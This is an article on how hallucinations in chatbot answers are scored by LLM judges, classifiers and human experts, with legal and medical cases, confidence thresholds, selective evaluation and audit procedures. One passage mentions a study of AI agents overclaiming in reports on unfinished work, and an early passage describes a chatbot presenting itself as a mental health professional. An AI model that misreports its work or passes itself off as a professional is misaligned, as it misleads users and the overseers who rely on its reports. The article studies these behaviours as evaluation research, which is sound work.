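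The classifier that Hussain and colleagues built caught this reply, giving it a 79% probability of being a hallucination. It gave only a 0.05% probability to another hallucination, in which the chatbot told a distressed user to contact a "mental health professional (like me)". They attribute the miss partly to the reply's cautious wording, which the classifier uses along with other features. A direct question in the rubric, such as whether the chatbot claims to be human or to hold a licence, would not depend on how cautiously the reply was worded.

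### Scorers on rare errors in mental health

Hussain and colleagues collected 4,418 chatbot responses with 87 hallucinations (2.0%) and, separately, 3,368 responses with 124 omissions (3.7%). Three annotators from different groups, including clinicians, patients and carers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

The paper gives the accuracy of LLM judges as 52% in its abstract and 54% in its introduction. The second figure matches GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, which scored 54.6% on hallucinations. The published figures fit a balanced sample of 87 hallucinations and 87 other responses, in which the judge flagged about eight of the hallucinations and none of the others. Its accuracy was therefore close to 50% because it accepted almost every response, not because it was guessing. If it behaved the same way on all 4,418 responses, its accuracy would be 98.2%,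 compared with 98.0% for a program that accepted everything, and it would still miss nine in ten hallucinations.

The same problem affects the newer judges' results. GPT-5 was 93.6% accurate and o3 was 94.3% accurate, far above GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-5 caught only 15% of hallucinations and o3 only 8%. Their scores imply that about 4% of the responses in the sample were hallucinated, so a judge that accepted every response would have been about 96% accurate, higher than either model.

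Researchers often report F1 instead of accuracy for this reason. It combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 100% and a recall of 9.3%, which gives an F1 of 0.17. A simple average would be 0.55. The formula leaves out correctly accepted responses, so a scorer cannot get a high F1 by accepting everything. But F1 depends on how common errors are, because precision does.

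Hussain and colleagues' own method uses features designed with clinical experts. A language model rates each response for contradictions, invented names, factual accuracy, hedging and professional tone, and a conventional classifier learns from the human labels how to combine the ratings. The method reached an F1 of 0.717 for hallucinations and 0.637 for omissions.

The classifier results fit a balanced sample, although the paper presents them as results under realistic imbalance. The hallucination classifier had a precision of 77% and a recall of 67%. If only 2% of responses were hallucinated, its accuracy would be 99%, but the paper reports 75%. In a balanced sample, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the omission classifier's score.

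A classifier with the same recall and false-alarm rate would flag about 940 of the full 4,418 responses, and 59 of those would be hallucinations. Its precision would be 6% and its F1 about 0.11. Experts could find two thirds of the hallucinations by reading only the flagged responses, about a fifth of the total. This is useful but much less impressive than one would expect from an F1 of 0.717.

It is also unclear how much the expert-designed features contributed. A classifier using only text statistics, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.661. Another, using basic text statistics and a single probability from Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.727. Scores for the same method often varied by about 0.1 between parts of the data, so these differences are small by comparison. Training on human labels may have mattered more than the choice of features.

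Clinical training did not help people match the labels. Nine licensed providers had an average F1 of 0.426, compared with 0.667 for 15 members of the public. Both groups were small, and the labels do not represent a purely clinical standard because they required agreement between people with different backgrounds.

Labelled examples can give the judges some of the knowledge they lack. On a public set of mental health conversations, GPT-5's F1 score for detecting hallucinations rose from 0.230 with no examples in its instructions to 0.516 with eight.

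### Real sources that do not support the claim

The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised its research tool Lexis+ AI as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* examines this claim and those of other vendors. A link shows that the cited case exists, but the case may be irrelevant to the sentence that cites it.

The *Miranda* citation for a right to same-sex marriage is an error of this kind. A scorer that looks up case names finds *Miranda*, and a scorer that searches for the claim confirms it, so both accept the citation. A lawyer knows that *Miranda* decided a different issue and that the right citation is *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

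The HalluHard judge opens the source, which is enough to catch an error this plain. Legal opinions can mislead even a scorer that reads them in full, because some sentences do not state the law but come from a dissent or summarise an argument that the court goes on to reject. Lawyers learn to check whose view a passage expresses, and a rubric can include that check for a model to follow.

Expertise helps only if someone uses it to check the output. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites April 2026 news reports that a leading law firm had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in one of its court filings.

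### True rules applied to the wrong case

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long they have to respond to an eviction claim but does not say where they live. The chatbot gives the deadline for one American state. A scorer finds that deadline on an official court website and accepts the answer. But the tenant lives in another state and misses the deadline there. A housing lawyer would have asked where the tenant lived before answering.

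Evaluators can prevent some of these errors by recording the place, date and relevant edition of the rules with each question and giving them to the scorer. This would help with the outdated guideline editions in the cardiology audit. In the tenant's case, retrieval cannot find the missing fact because it is not in any document. The scorer instead needs a criterion that a response which depends on an unstated fact should include either a question about that fact or an explicit assumption.

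Tests written by professionals can hide this problem. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks present facts that lawyers have selected and ordered, while people without lawyers leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. In American state courts, about three quarters of civil cases involve at least one party without a lawyer. Lou and Shin also cite a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in missing details with their own assumptions 41.1% of the time.

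Their experiment tests only part of their argument. When they added typing errors or irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions, the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. They did not remove legally important facts from any question, and the newest model dates from April 2025.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a related medical study, in which 21 models diagnosed more accurately with full clinical information and did worse at listing the possible diagnoses when information was missing. A scorer built on such a model may well have the same weakness.

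### Lost qualifiers and reversed causes

A few words can make a statement of a legal rule false. One question in LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, includes the statement that payment is "in any case compulsory" for a contract to count as a simple agency contract. The words "in any case" make this false, because under Swiss law, which governs the question, an agent is owed payment only if the parties agreed on it or it is customary.

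An automated scorer that relies on shared wording, as Godbole and Jia's 2024 scorers did, can easily miss such a change because nearly every other word matches the source. Someone trained in Swiss contract law knows that unpaid agency exists and would question "in any case". Newer models given the statute would probably catch this too, but if a scorer is given only a search snippet, the condition may not be in it.

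Reversed causes are harder to find by searching, because the general statement behind them is often true. HLTH (2026), a health-technology community, describes a test about a patient with a dry cough who was taking enalapril, a blood pressure drug. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of enalapril, and several models blamed the drug. But the patient's cough had begun before the first dose. Some models advised stopping the drug, which could leave the patient's blood pressure untreated and the real cause of the cough unexamined.

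A scorer that checks the claim "enalapril can cause a dry cough" will find plenty of support. It can detect the error only with the patient's timeline, which may be lost when the response is split into claims. Clinicians routinely check the order of events, although any careful reader could do so here.

Models can make errors even when they have the timeline. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, correctly concluded that the cough came first but did not apply that conclusion. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* suggests that the models gave more weight to the familiar link between drug and cough than to the dates.

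Errors that need an expert's knowledge of context may make up most of the hallucinations that remain in strong models' answers. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models and reports that physicians traced 64% to 72% of the residual hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. It defines a medical hallucination as an output that is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. If the physicians are right, giving a scorer more medical literature would address only about a third of these errors. To catch the rest, the scorer would need the patient's record and the ability to reason about it.

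That percentage is uncertain because physicians often classify the same error differently. In the same paper, seven medical experts labelled model outputs on 20 case reports, and their agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors it describes are also becoming less common. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than 97% of questions correctly when told to reason step by step, compared with 87.6% without that instruction.

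Models also differ greatly in how well they track the order of events. When asked for a timeline of a case, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6%, compared with 0.25% for o1, a reasoning model from the same company. A model that rarely confuses the order of events is probably also better at checking a timeline, though writing one and checking one are different tasks.

### Experts, laypeople and models on the same answers

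In *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) directly compared experts, laypeople and language models. They had GPT-3.5 write answers to real health questions, most with a deliberate hallucination, and asked each group to identify the hallucinated answers. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contradicted known facts, itself or the question, so some evasive answers counted even though they were not false. The 30 experts had at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, and the 30 laypeople had no medical background.

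Agarwal and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding hallucinated answers and for recognising correct ones. Across three sets of questions, the experts averaged about 0.70 and the laypeople about 0.57. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored about the same as the laypeople.

They then asked the experts to explain how they had reached their verdicts and added the explanations to the models' instructions. GPT-4's macro-F1 rose by five to seven percentage points on each set. The table shows the results for HealthQA, the largest set. The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy and recall, assuming that three quarters of the answers were hallucinated, as in the full dataset.

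| Checker | Macro-F1 | Hallucinated answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.79 | 78% | 90% |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with experts' reasoning | 0.64 | 99% | 27% |

The experts did better because they found more errors; all three groups accepted about nine in ten correct answers. With the experts' reasoning, GPT-4 caught almost every hallucination on HealthQA but also rejected most of the correct answers. On MedicationQA, a set of questions about drugs, the reasoning increased the share of hallucinations it caught from about 45% to 59%, with no increase in false alarms.

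The method saves little expert time, because an expert has to read each answer before explaining what is wrong with it. The explanation may also reveal the verdict. It would be better to turn recurring explanations into general instructions for new answers, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test this. The experts said they relied on their own knowledge and on medical websites such as UpToDate and the NHS site. A current model with web access can consult many of the same sites, so GPT-4's result from memory is weak evidence of how well a scorer would do today.

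### Cases on which competent readers differ

Experts may label the same output differently because they notice different faults, not because they disagree. In one example from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, GPT-4o wrote a timeline for a patient with weakness, bruising and loose teeth, and three annotators each found a different fault. The first noticed that it left out stomach surgery six years earlier, which was important for the diagnosis. The second thought the content was accurate but that the timeline did not account for when the patient had seen a doctor. The third found that it placed some findings at the wrong times. All three could be right, and they could combine the faults they found through discussion or a rubric.

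In other cases, readers see the same passage and source and still disagree. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries by ten language models and added two labels for such cases. A "benign" hallucination is information that is not in the article but is supported by general knowledge, and a "questionable" one is unclear. Agreement among annotators was low for both labels. Automated detectors reached only about 50% accuracy on the dataset, partly because it was built from articles on which detectors often disagreed.

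Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, showed that some of this difficulty comes from missing criteria. Their best judge, o3-mini from January 2025, had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% when it received only instructions, the article and the summary. This rose to 84.0% when it also received nine other summaries of the same article with the annotators' labels and notes. Taking a majority vote across several models did not improve on this.

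The examples may have helped the judge find specific errors as well as learn the annotators' standards, because different models can make the same mistake about an article and the labels on one summary can reveal an error in another. A general rubric would probably help less. Evaluators also need labelled summaries of each article before they can use the method.

The 84.0% figure leaves out the benign and questionable cases, which make up 151 of the 750 summaries. The judge flagged 81% of the clear hallucinations and 13% of the faithful summaries, but just over half of the questionable ones (38 of 67). Tamber and colleagues also asked it to label benign cases as a separate category, and it identified only 10 of 84. A stronger model might predict the annotators' majority more often, but matching the majority does not make a verdict correct when the annotators were split.

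How an evaluator treats these cases can change the result more than the choice of scorer does. In FaithBench, 53% of summaries are hallucinated if only clear hallucinations count, 62% if questionable ones also count, and 73% if benign ones count too. The ranking of the ten models also depends on which types count. An evaluator can make this choice visible by reporting the three groups separately.

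## Choosing which cases go to an expert

Experts can usually read only a few hundred of the thousands of verdicts that a scorer produces, so evaluators try to send them the verdicts most likely to be wrong and those where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Signs that a verdict may be wrong

Evaluators most often use the scorer's confidence to choose cases. They can ask an LLM judge to state how likely its verdict is to be right. They can also use token-level confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to the word "true" or "false" as it wrote the verdict. Decision models, a newer kind of scorer, write no text and return only a verdict with a probability for each possible label.

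Judge models' confidence tends to be too high. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, a general model from 2026, with five decision models on 9,852 items. It counts false and unsupported statements, broken instructions and self-contradictions as hallucinations. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Sending experts every verdict below 0.9 would have them review 12% of the verdicts to find 31% of the errors, which is better than picking at random but would miss most of the errors. One of the decision models reached 0.9 on only a quarter of its verdicts, so the same cut-off would send experts the other three quarters.

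Low confidence can still be a good reason to get a second opinion. When Liu and colleagues passed a decision model's least confident verdicts to a second decision model, balanced accuracy rose by two to three points on false statements and on statements that a supplied source did not support, but it did not rise on contradictions within a response.

Evaluators can also run the scorer several times and escalate the cases on which its verdict changes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged AI agents' reports on 774 pieces of unfinished work, judging each report eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, leaving 69 to escalate. Repeated runs don't reveal the error when a scorer misreads a source in the same way every time. Rewording the instructions is a harder test than repeating them. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found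 in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that JEV, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, changed none of its verdicts over 96 repeated requests but changed four of 48 when they paraphrased the instructions.

Disagreement between two different scorers can reveal more. In the cardiology audit, claims that the first model accepted but the second disputed were wrong far more often than claims both accepted. But the undisputed claims were so much more numerous that they contained about two thirds of the errors the first model had missed. This estimate is based on only five errors.

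Different scorers also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM judges 84 items that a decision model had gotten wrong with high confidence. The judges repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their mistakes had been independent of the decision model's.

Failed retrieval is a simpler signal because it does not depend on the model's self-assessment. The cited page may not open, the search may return nothing on the subject, or the sources may contradict each other. Fan and colleagues' automated judge accepts legal claims whose sources will not open. Sending these claims to a lawyer instead would take more time but would not hide the errors among them.

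### Weighing the error against the harm

A likely error may matter little, and an unlikely one may be dangerous. For critical cases, evaluators can combine the two in one rule: send a case for review if

probability of error × harm > cost of review.

Suppose a claim about a drug dose has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the evaluators value the harm from a wrong dose at 5,000. The expected harm is 100, so a review costing 30 is worthwhile. Suppose also that a claim about the year the drug came onto the market has a 40% chance of being wrong, but the harm is only 50. The expected harm is then 20, and the same review would cost more than it saves. Any unit works as long as harm and cost are both measured in it.

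A review is worth its cost when the probability that the scorer is wrong exceeds the cost divided by the harm, which is 0.6% for the dose and 60% for the year. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage in the most serious cases. If a scorer reports 99.5% confidence in its verdict on the dose, the expected harm is calculated as 25, which is too little to justify a review. But if such verdicts are wrong 2% of the time, the expected harm is actually 100, and the evaluator has skipped a review worth more than three times its cost.

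The rule also assumes that the expert will catch the error. If experts catch only 70% of wrong doses, review reduces expected harm by 70 instead of 100, and 70 still exceeds 30.

Few evaluators can put a price on every kind of mistake. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, use a rougher method to select claims from deep research reports, the long documents that AI agents write after searching the web. Such a report can contain hundreds of claims, and Huang and colleagues gave experts 40 from each. Every claim has an importance score:

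- 5: the report's main conclusion depends on it
- 4: key evidence for such a claim
- 3: helpful secondary evidence
- 2: minor background
- 1: irrelevant or redundant

Each level has a quota. In the paper's example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. For a sample of 40 claims, the quotas are 16, 14, 8, 2 and 0. If a level has too few claims to fill its quota, the other levels share the unused places.

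Within each level, claims that an automated scorer marks as unsupported are more likely to be drawn than those it marks as supported. The scorer is based on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Supported claims have a weight of 1, and the evaluator chooses a higher weight for unsupported ones. If that weight is 3 and a level contains 60 supported and 20 unsupported claims, the first claim drawn has a 50% chance of being unsupported, although only a quarter of the claims are.

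Because supported claims keep some weight, experts see a few that the scorer rated safe. The quotas also ensure that they see important claims even if the scorer flags none of them. But the importance scale measures how much a claim matters to the report's argument, not how much harm an error could cause. A wrong dose mentioned in passing would score 2 and probably never reach an expert. A medical evaluator would need to base the scale on possible harm to patients.

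### Selective evaluation

Both approaches leave open how many wrong verdicts remain among the cases that no expert reads. Selective evaluation is a way of limiting that number. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version for LLM judges that works as follows:

1. People label a calibration set, which is a sample of cases like those the scorer will judge later. The evaluators choose the highest error rate they will tolerate.
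2. The scorer judges the same cases and gives a confidence for each verdict.
3. Starting from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, the evaluators count the verdicts that reach it and the wrong ones among them. From these counts they calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
4. They lower the threshold in steps and stop at the last one where the bound is still within the limit.
5. In new cases, verdicts that reach the threshold stand. The others go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and the cases that no model can settle are left for people.

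A verdict that stands without review is called a kept verdict below, whether it flags a claim or accepts it.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on preferences, not hallucinations: the judge had to predict which of two texts most people would prefer. In one test on summaries, they set a limit of 10% and used three models from 2023 and 2024, the strongest of which was GPT-4 Turbo. The method kept 55.7% of the verdicts and met the limit in 90.8% of 1,000 repetitions, just above their 90% target. A simpler rule, keeping every verdict in which GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was at least 0.9, kept 89.6% of the verdicts but met the limit in only 42% of repetitions.

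They also replaced the judge's own confidence with a measure of uncertainty based on how much simulated annotators disagreed. They simulated five annotators by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of how one human annotator had labelled other cases. On one set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 22 percentage points to about 10.

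### Searching before escalating

An automated score may be uncertain only because the scorer lacks a fact that a web search would supply. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore adds a search step before expert review. One threshold determines which cases go to the search, and a second determines which of those then go to the expert.

The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If *p* is the probability it gives to "true", its uncertainty is

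*U* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*),

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 0.5. If *U* is no higher than the first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the new uncertainty is no higher than the second threshold, the second verdict stands. If it is higher, the system abstains and marks the case for human review.

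To set the thresholds, the evaluators run both stages on every case in the calibration set. For each possible pair of thresholds, they count the kept verdicts, *m*, and the wrong ones among them, *w*. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives an upper bound on the true error rate:

upper bound = BetaInv(1 − δ; *w* + 1, *m* − *w*).

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution, and most statistical software includes it. The term δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, here 5%. If the true error rate were above the bound, a sample with this few errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

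For example, if 6 of 300 kept verdicts are wrong, the error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is 3.9%. That just satisfies a limit of 4%, and a seventh error would raise the bound to 4.3%. If none of the 300 is wrong, the bound is still 1%. The evaluators choose the pair of thresholds that keeps the most verdicts without the bound exceeding the limit.

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on four sets of 2,000 factual questions. The table shows the share of verdicts kept (coverage) when Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, judged its own answers.

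| Questions | 20% limit, no search | 20% limit, with search | 20% limit, with search, corrected | 5% limit, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% | 12% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% | 0% |

The search stage greatly increased coverage at the 20% error limit. But the judge with search results reached 100% coverage on TriviaQA and PopQA only because its error rates there, 16% and 12%, were below the limit even when it kept every verdict. At a limit of 5%, which is closer to what a hallucination evaluation would need, none of the four judges kept more than 21% of its verdicts on any set.

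About three quarters of the gain in coverage on HotpotQA came from asking the judge again with a different prompt, although Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence. In a control that used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty, coverage still rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were included. Real search results also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, often because the sources disagreed or were only partly relevant.

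The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the method tries many pairs on the calibration set and picks the best. A pair can therefore pass by luck. The corrected column shows the results when each pair needs much stronger evidence to pass, which reduces coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues consider this correction far too strict, since neighbouring thresholds keep almost the same verdicts, and the average error rate stayed within the limit in all their tests even without it. But that average is taken over 100 random splits of the data, so it does not show how often a single calibration exceeded the limit.

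The experiments did not involve experts, and no person reviewed the cases on which the system abstained. The four judges had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, set the truth labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. The results depended heavily on the choice of labels. At a limit of 15%, Qwen3-14B kept 56% of its verdicts on NQ-Open with these labels, but none when an answer had to match the reference word for word. If evaluators use expert labels instead, the bound will depend on the experts' mistakes.

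### What the limit does not cover

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues state that changing the task, the judge or the model being judged requires a new calibration, so an evaluator comparing ten models needs labels for all ten. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a judge's error rates do not in general carry over from one AI agent to another, because they can depend on the records the judge reads. However, when Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, the old thresholds still kept the error rate within the limit, even though many of the pages had changed.

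A judge's confidence must also be higher on the cases where people are more likely to agree with it. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that GPT-4's agreement with people did not always rise with its confidence, even when that confidence was estimated with Jung and colleagues' simulated annotators. A cluster of high-confidence errors can stop the search for a threshold early, leaving nearly every case for people to review. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that the ranking gets worse as a judge has more answers to choose from, though a verdict on a hallucination usually has only two options.

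A single limit on the overall error rate can also hide a group of cases in which the scorer does badly. Suppose a scorer keeps 1,000 verdicts, 900 about general facts and 100 about doses. If 1% of the first group and 25% of the second are wrong, the total is 34 errors, or 3.4%, which is within a 4% limit.

Li and colleagues had a similar result when they used JEV as a cheap first judge and passed its less confident verdicts to a stronger model. They chose one threshold from 96 labelled pairs of answers, aiming to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with the stronger model alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the combination was 0.8 points more accurate than Sol alone on ordinary comparisons but 4.8 points less accurate on difficult ones. Only 32 of the 96 pairs were difficult. When they set a separate threshold for each kind of task, using about 100 labels and a cautious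 lower bound, the risk of losing more than two points fell below 1%.

The limit is even less informative about missed hallucinations when errors are rare. In the invented dataset, 3% of claims are false, so the program that accepts every claim would make about 60 errors in a calibration set of 2,000. Sixty errors give an upper bound of 3.7%, which is below a limit of 4%, so the program could pass the formal test without catching any hallucinations.

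A limit on wrong verdicts can also favour the scorer that misses more hallucinations. On responses checked against a source, Liu and colleagues found almost the same balanced accuracy for GPT-6 Sol and a decision model called Perplexity Decider. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the others, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. If 3% of responses were hallucinated, about 28% of GPT-6 Sol's verdicts would be wrong but only 4% of Perplexity Decider's, even though Perplexity Decider misses about five times as many hallucinations.

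Recall on real errors therefore needs its own bound. The same formula works, with *m* as the number of real errors in the calibration set and *w* as the number that the scorer accepted without escalating. If the scorer flagged or escalated all 59 real errors in a set, the upper bound on the share it misses would be 5%. But when only 3% of claims are false, experts would have to label about 2,000 randomly chosen claims to find 59 errors. The amount of labeling is probably why studies seldom report such a bound.

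### Confident errors

Escalating verdicts below a confidence threshold misses any error that the scorer makes with full confidence. JEV's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on most of the tasks that Li and colleagues tried. Across 4,850 items from three public benchmarks, JEV was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when it was 1. But 2,332 items had a confidence of 1, so the 2% that JEV got wrong amount to about 50 errors. A second opinion from GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge in the study, would have caught almost none of them, because it and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items.

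Some of the 50 were probably errors in the benchmarks. A member of the team rechecked some of the short factual answers and found that the evidence did not support the labels for 24 of the 26 that both models had supposedly judged wrongly.

An answer's style can also lead a scorer to make confident errors. Li and colleagues gave JEV pairs of answers in which the wrong one was more elaborately written. When JEV's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs, compared with 7 of 136 pairs in which both answers had the same style. Invented details can make an answer look more thorough, so a scorer may well be overconfident about fabricated answers in particular.

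Confidence failed completely on free text without a reference answer. Li and colleagues took 200 chatbot responses, half of which people had labelled as hallucinated, and asked three judges for a verdict on each without giving them a source.

| Judge | Agreement with labels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV (2026) | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 56.0% | 0.96 |

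Guessing would have matched 50% of the labels. JEV's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so a stricter confidence threshold would have kept fewer verdicts without making them more accurate. All three judges did better on summaries that came with the original document, matching 69% to 70% of the labels. The two sets of texts differ in other ways too, so the document may not explain all of the improvement.

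The result shows that a judge's high confidence is not evidence of accuracy on a kind of text for which nobody has tested that confidence. Current models may still be able to judge free text, since Li and colleagues did not run GPT-6 on these responses, none of the judges could search the web, and the labels may be as unreliable as those on the short answers.

Experts will find errors of this kind only if some of the cases they read are chosen independently of the scorer's signals. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which two models matched merchants to database records. The system set aside 367 uncertain cases for review, but it accepted another 46 in which it had wrongly concluded that no record matched. It would have accepted these even with the confidence threshold at zero. The paper concludes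 that an audit must sample accepted labels as well as settle the uncertain ones.

The sample has to be random, with a known chance of selection for every case, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* also recommends. Evaluators need those chances to estimate the error rate, because a rate based on escalated cases alone would be biased. Random checks find individual errors slowly, since 300 accepted claims in the invented dataset would contain only about three. But if experts checked 300 random accepted claims and found no errors, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate among all accepted claims is below about 1%, which they couldn't do by reviewing any number of escalated cases.

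## How experts review cases, and how reliable they are

Experts make mistakes too, especially when they check long texts from memory. How evaluators organize the review affects how many of those mistakes end up in the expert labels.

### A review step by step

A sound review of a single claim runs as follows:

1. The expert reads the claim with the user's question, the full response and any source the model cited. The scorer's verdict stays hidden, and so does the reason for choosing the claim.
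2. The expert records a first verdict: supported, contradicted, or not settled by the evidence. An option to answer "I would need to look this up" discourages guessing.
3. The expert finds a source and copies out the passage that decides the matter.
4. The expert writes a sentence or two explaining the verdict and how serious any error is.
5. Only then does the expert see the scorer's verdict and evidence. The expert may change the verdict, and the evaluators keep both versions.
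6. A second expert repeats the first four steps on a random share of the claims. If the two disagree, an adjudicator reads both sets of reasons and sources, then decides or records that the claim has no agreed answer.

The evaluators also mix in known-answer items, which are claims they have already settled, some true and some false. They use the expert's score on these items to estimate how reliable the expert's other labels are.

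Reviewing text in small pieces can reveal errors that an overall impression hides. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had people rate chatbots' medical answers as a whole and then section by section. Most of the longer answers that received the highest possible accuracy rating contained at least one section that the study later counted as wrong.

Looking up sources may help reviewers catch errors more than medical training does. In the same study, medical professionals caught 12% of the errors that a later panel of doctors recognized, students in medical training caught 22%, and AI researchers caught 37%. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, but the professionals weren't required to. The groups read different sections, so the comparison is rough.

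Reviewers can give a case the same label and still disagree, and their written reasons can show where. One chatbot wrote that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake, and added several claims about supplements. A fact-checker and a doctor both recorded a major error. The fact-checker had found a hospital leaflet that put teenagers' needs at 30–50% above the standard intake. The doctor accepted most of the criticism but wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake.

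Experts also need to work within their own specialty and in short sessions. In a pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues found that a researcher who trained language models with reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, a neighboring topic. Attention also fell as sessions went on. The team therefore built an interface that links each claim to its place in the report and lets experts stop and resume later.

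### Specialists alone and as auditors

In the main DeepFact study, published in March 2026, Huang and colleagues measured how often specialists were right. They recruited doctoral students who had published in their fields, which included control theory and public health. Each student wrote six research questions, which AI agents answered with long reports, and then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that only five experts took part.

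The experts labeled whole sentences, marking a sentence as unsupported if the evidence contradicted any part of it or left any part unsettled. An unsupported sentence was therefore not necessarily false. Of the 621 sentences, 143 had known answers and were hidden among the rest. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

The team made 120 of these items by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the names of two cited papers. In another, they changed a rate of about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they replaced "among the factors" with "the primary factor". The other 23 items were true sentences, each with a narrow claim and a citation. A language model and then a person had checked these against the source. When the experts later saw how the team had made the items, they confirmed 99.3%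 of the answers.

Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the items (87 of 143), although they had reported high confidence. Huang and colleagues then had them use a procedure called Audit-then-Score. An AI agent judges every claim and, when it disagrees with the current label, submits its own verdict with evidence. An auditor compares the agent's case with the reasoning behind the current label and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger. The procedure then scores the agent against the revised labels.

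The experts audited three agents in turn. The first was SmolAgents, a general web-search agent. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own agent, which reads whole documents and looks for details that their summaries omit. All three ran on models from 2025.

| Round | Agent audited | Correct on hidden items | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
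| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The paper's "four rounds" include the one without an agent. The three audits together took about half as long as the original labeling. Auditing every disagreement was not essential. In a replay of the data, auditing a random 75% of disagreements in each round still brought accuracy to 89.5%, but auditing 25% brought it only to 76.2%.

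The gain came from experts correcting wrong answers where the agent was right, according to the published breakdown of their decisions, whose totals match round 1. On 40 items the expert had been wrong and the agent was right, and the experts corrected 32. On 23 items the expert had been right and the agent was wrong, and the experts changed the right answer to a wrong one on only four. Both had been wrong on 16 items, and the audit corrected none of these.

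#### What the hidden items can and cannot measure

Someone who rejected every hidden item would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 were false. The experts' score of 60.8% when working alone was therefore low mostly because they missed errors. Depending on how they did on the 23 true items, they missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors when working alone and at most 11% after the last audit, which is a real improvement. But they could have reached the final score even if they had wrongly rejected 13 of the 23 true items, so it is weak evidence about false alarms.

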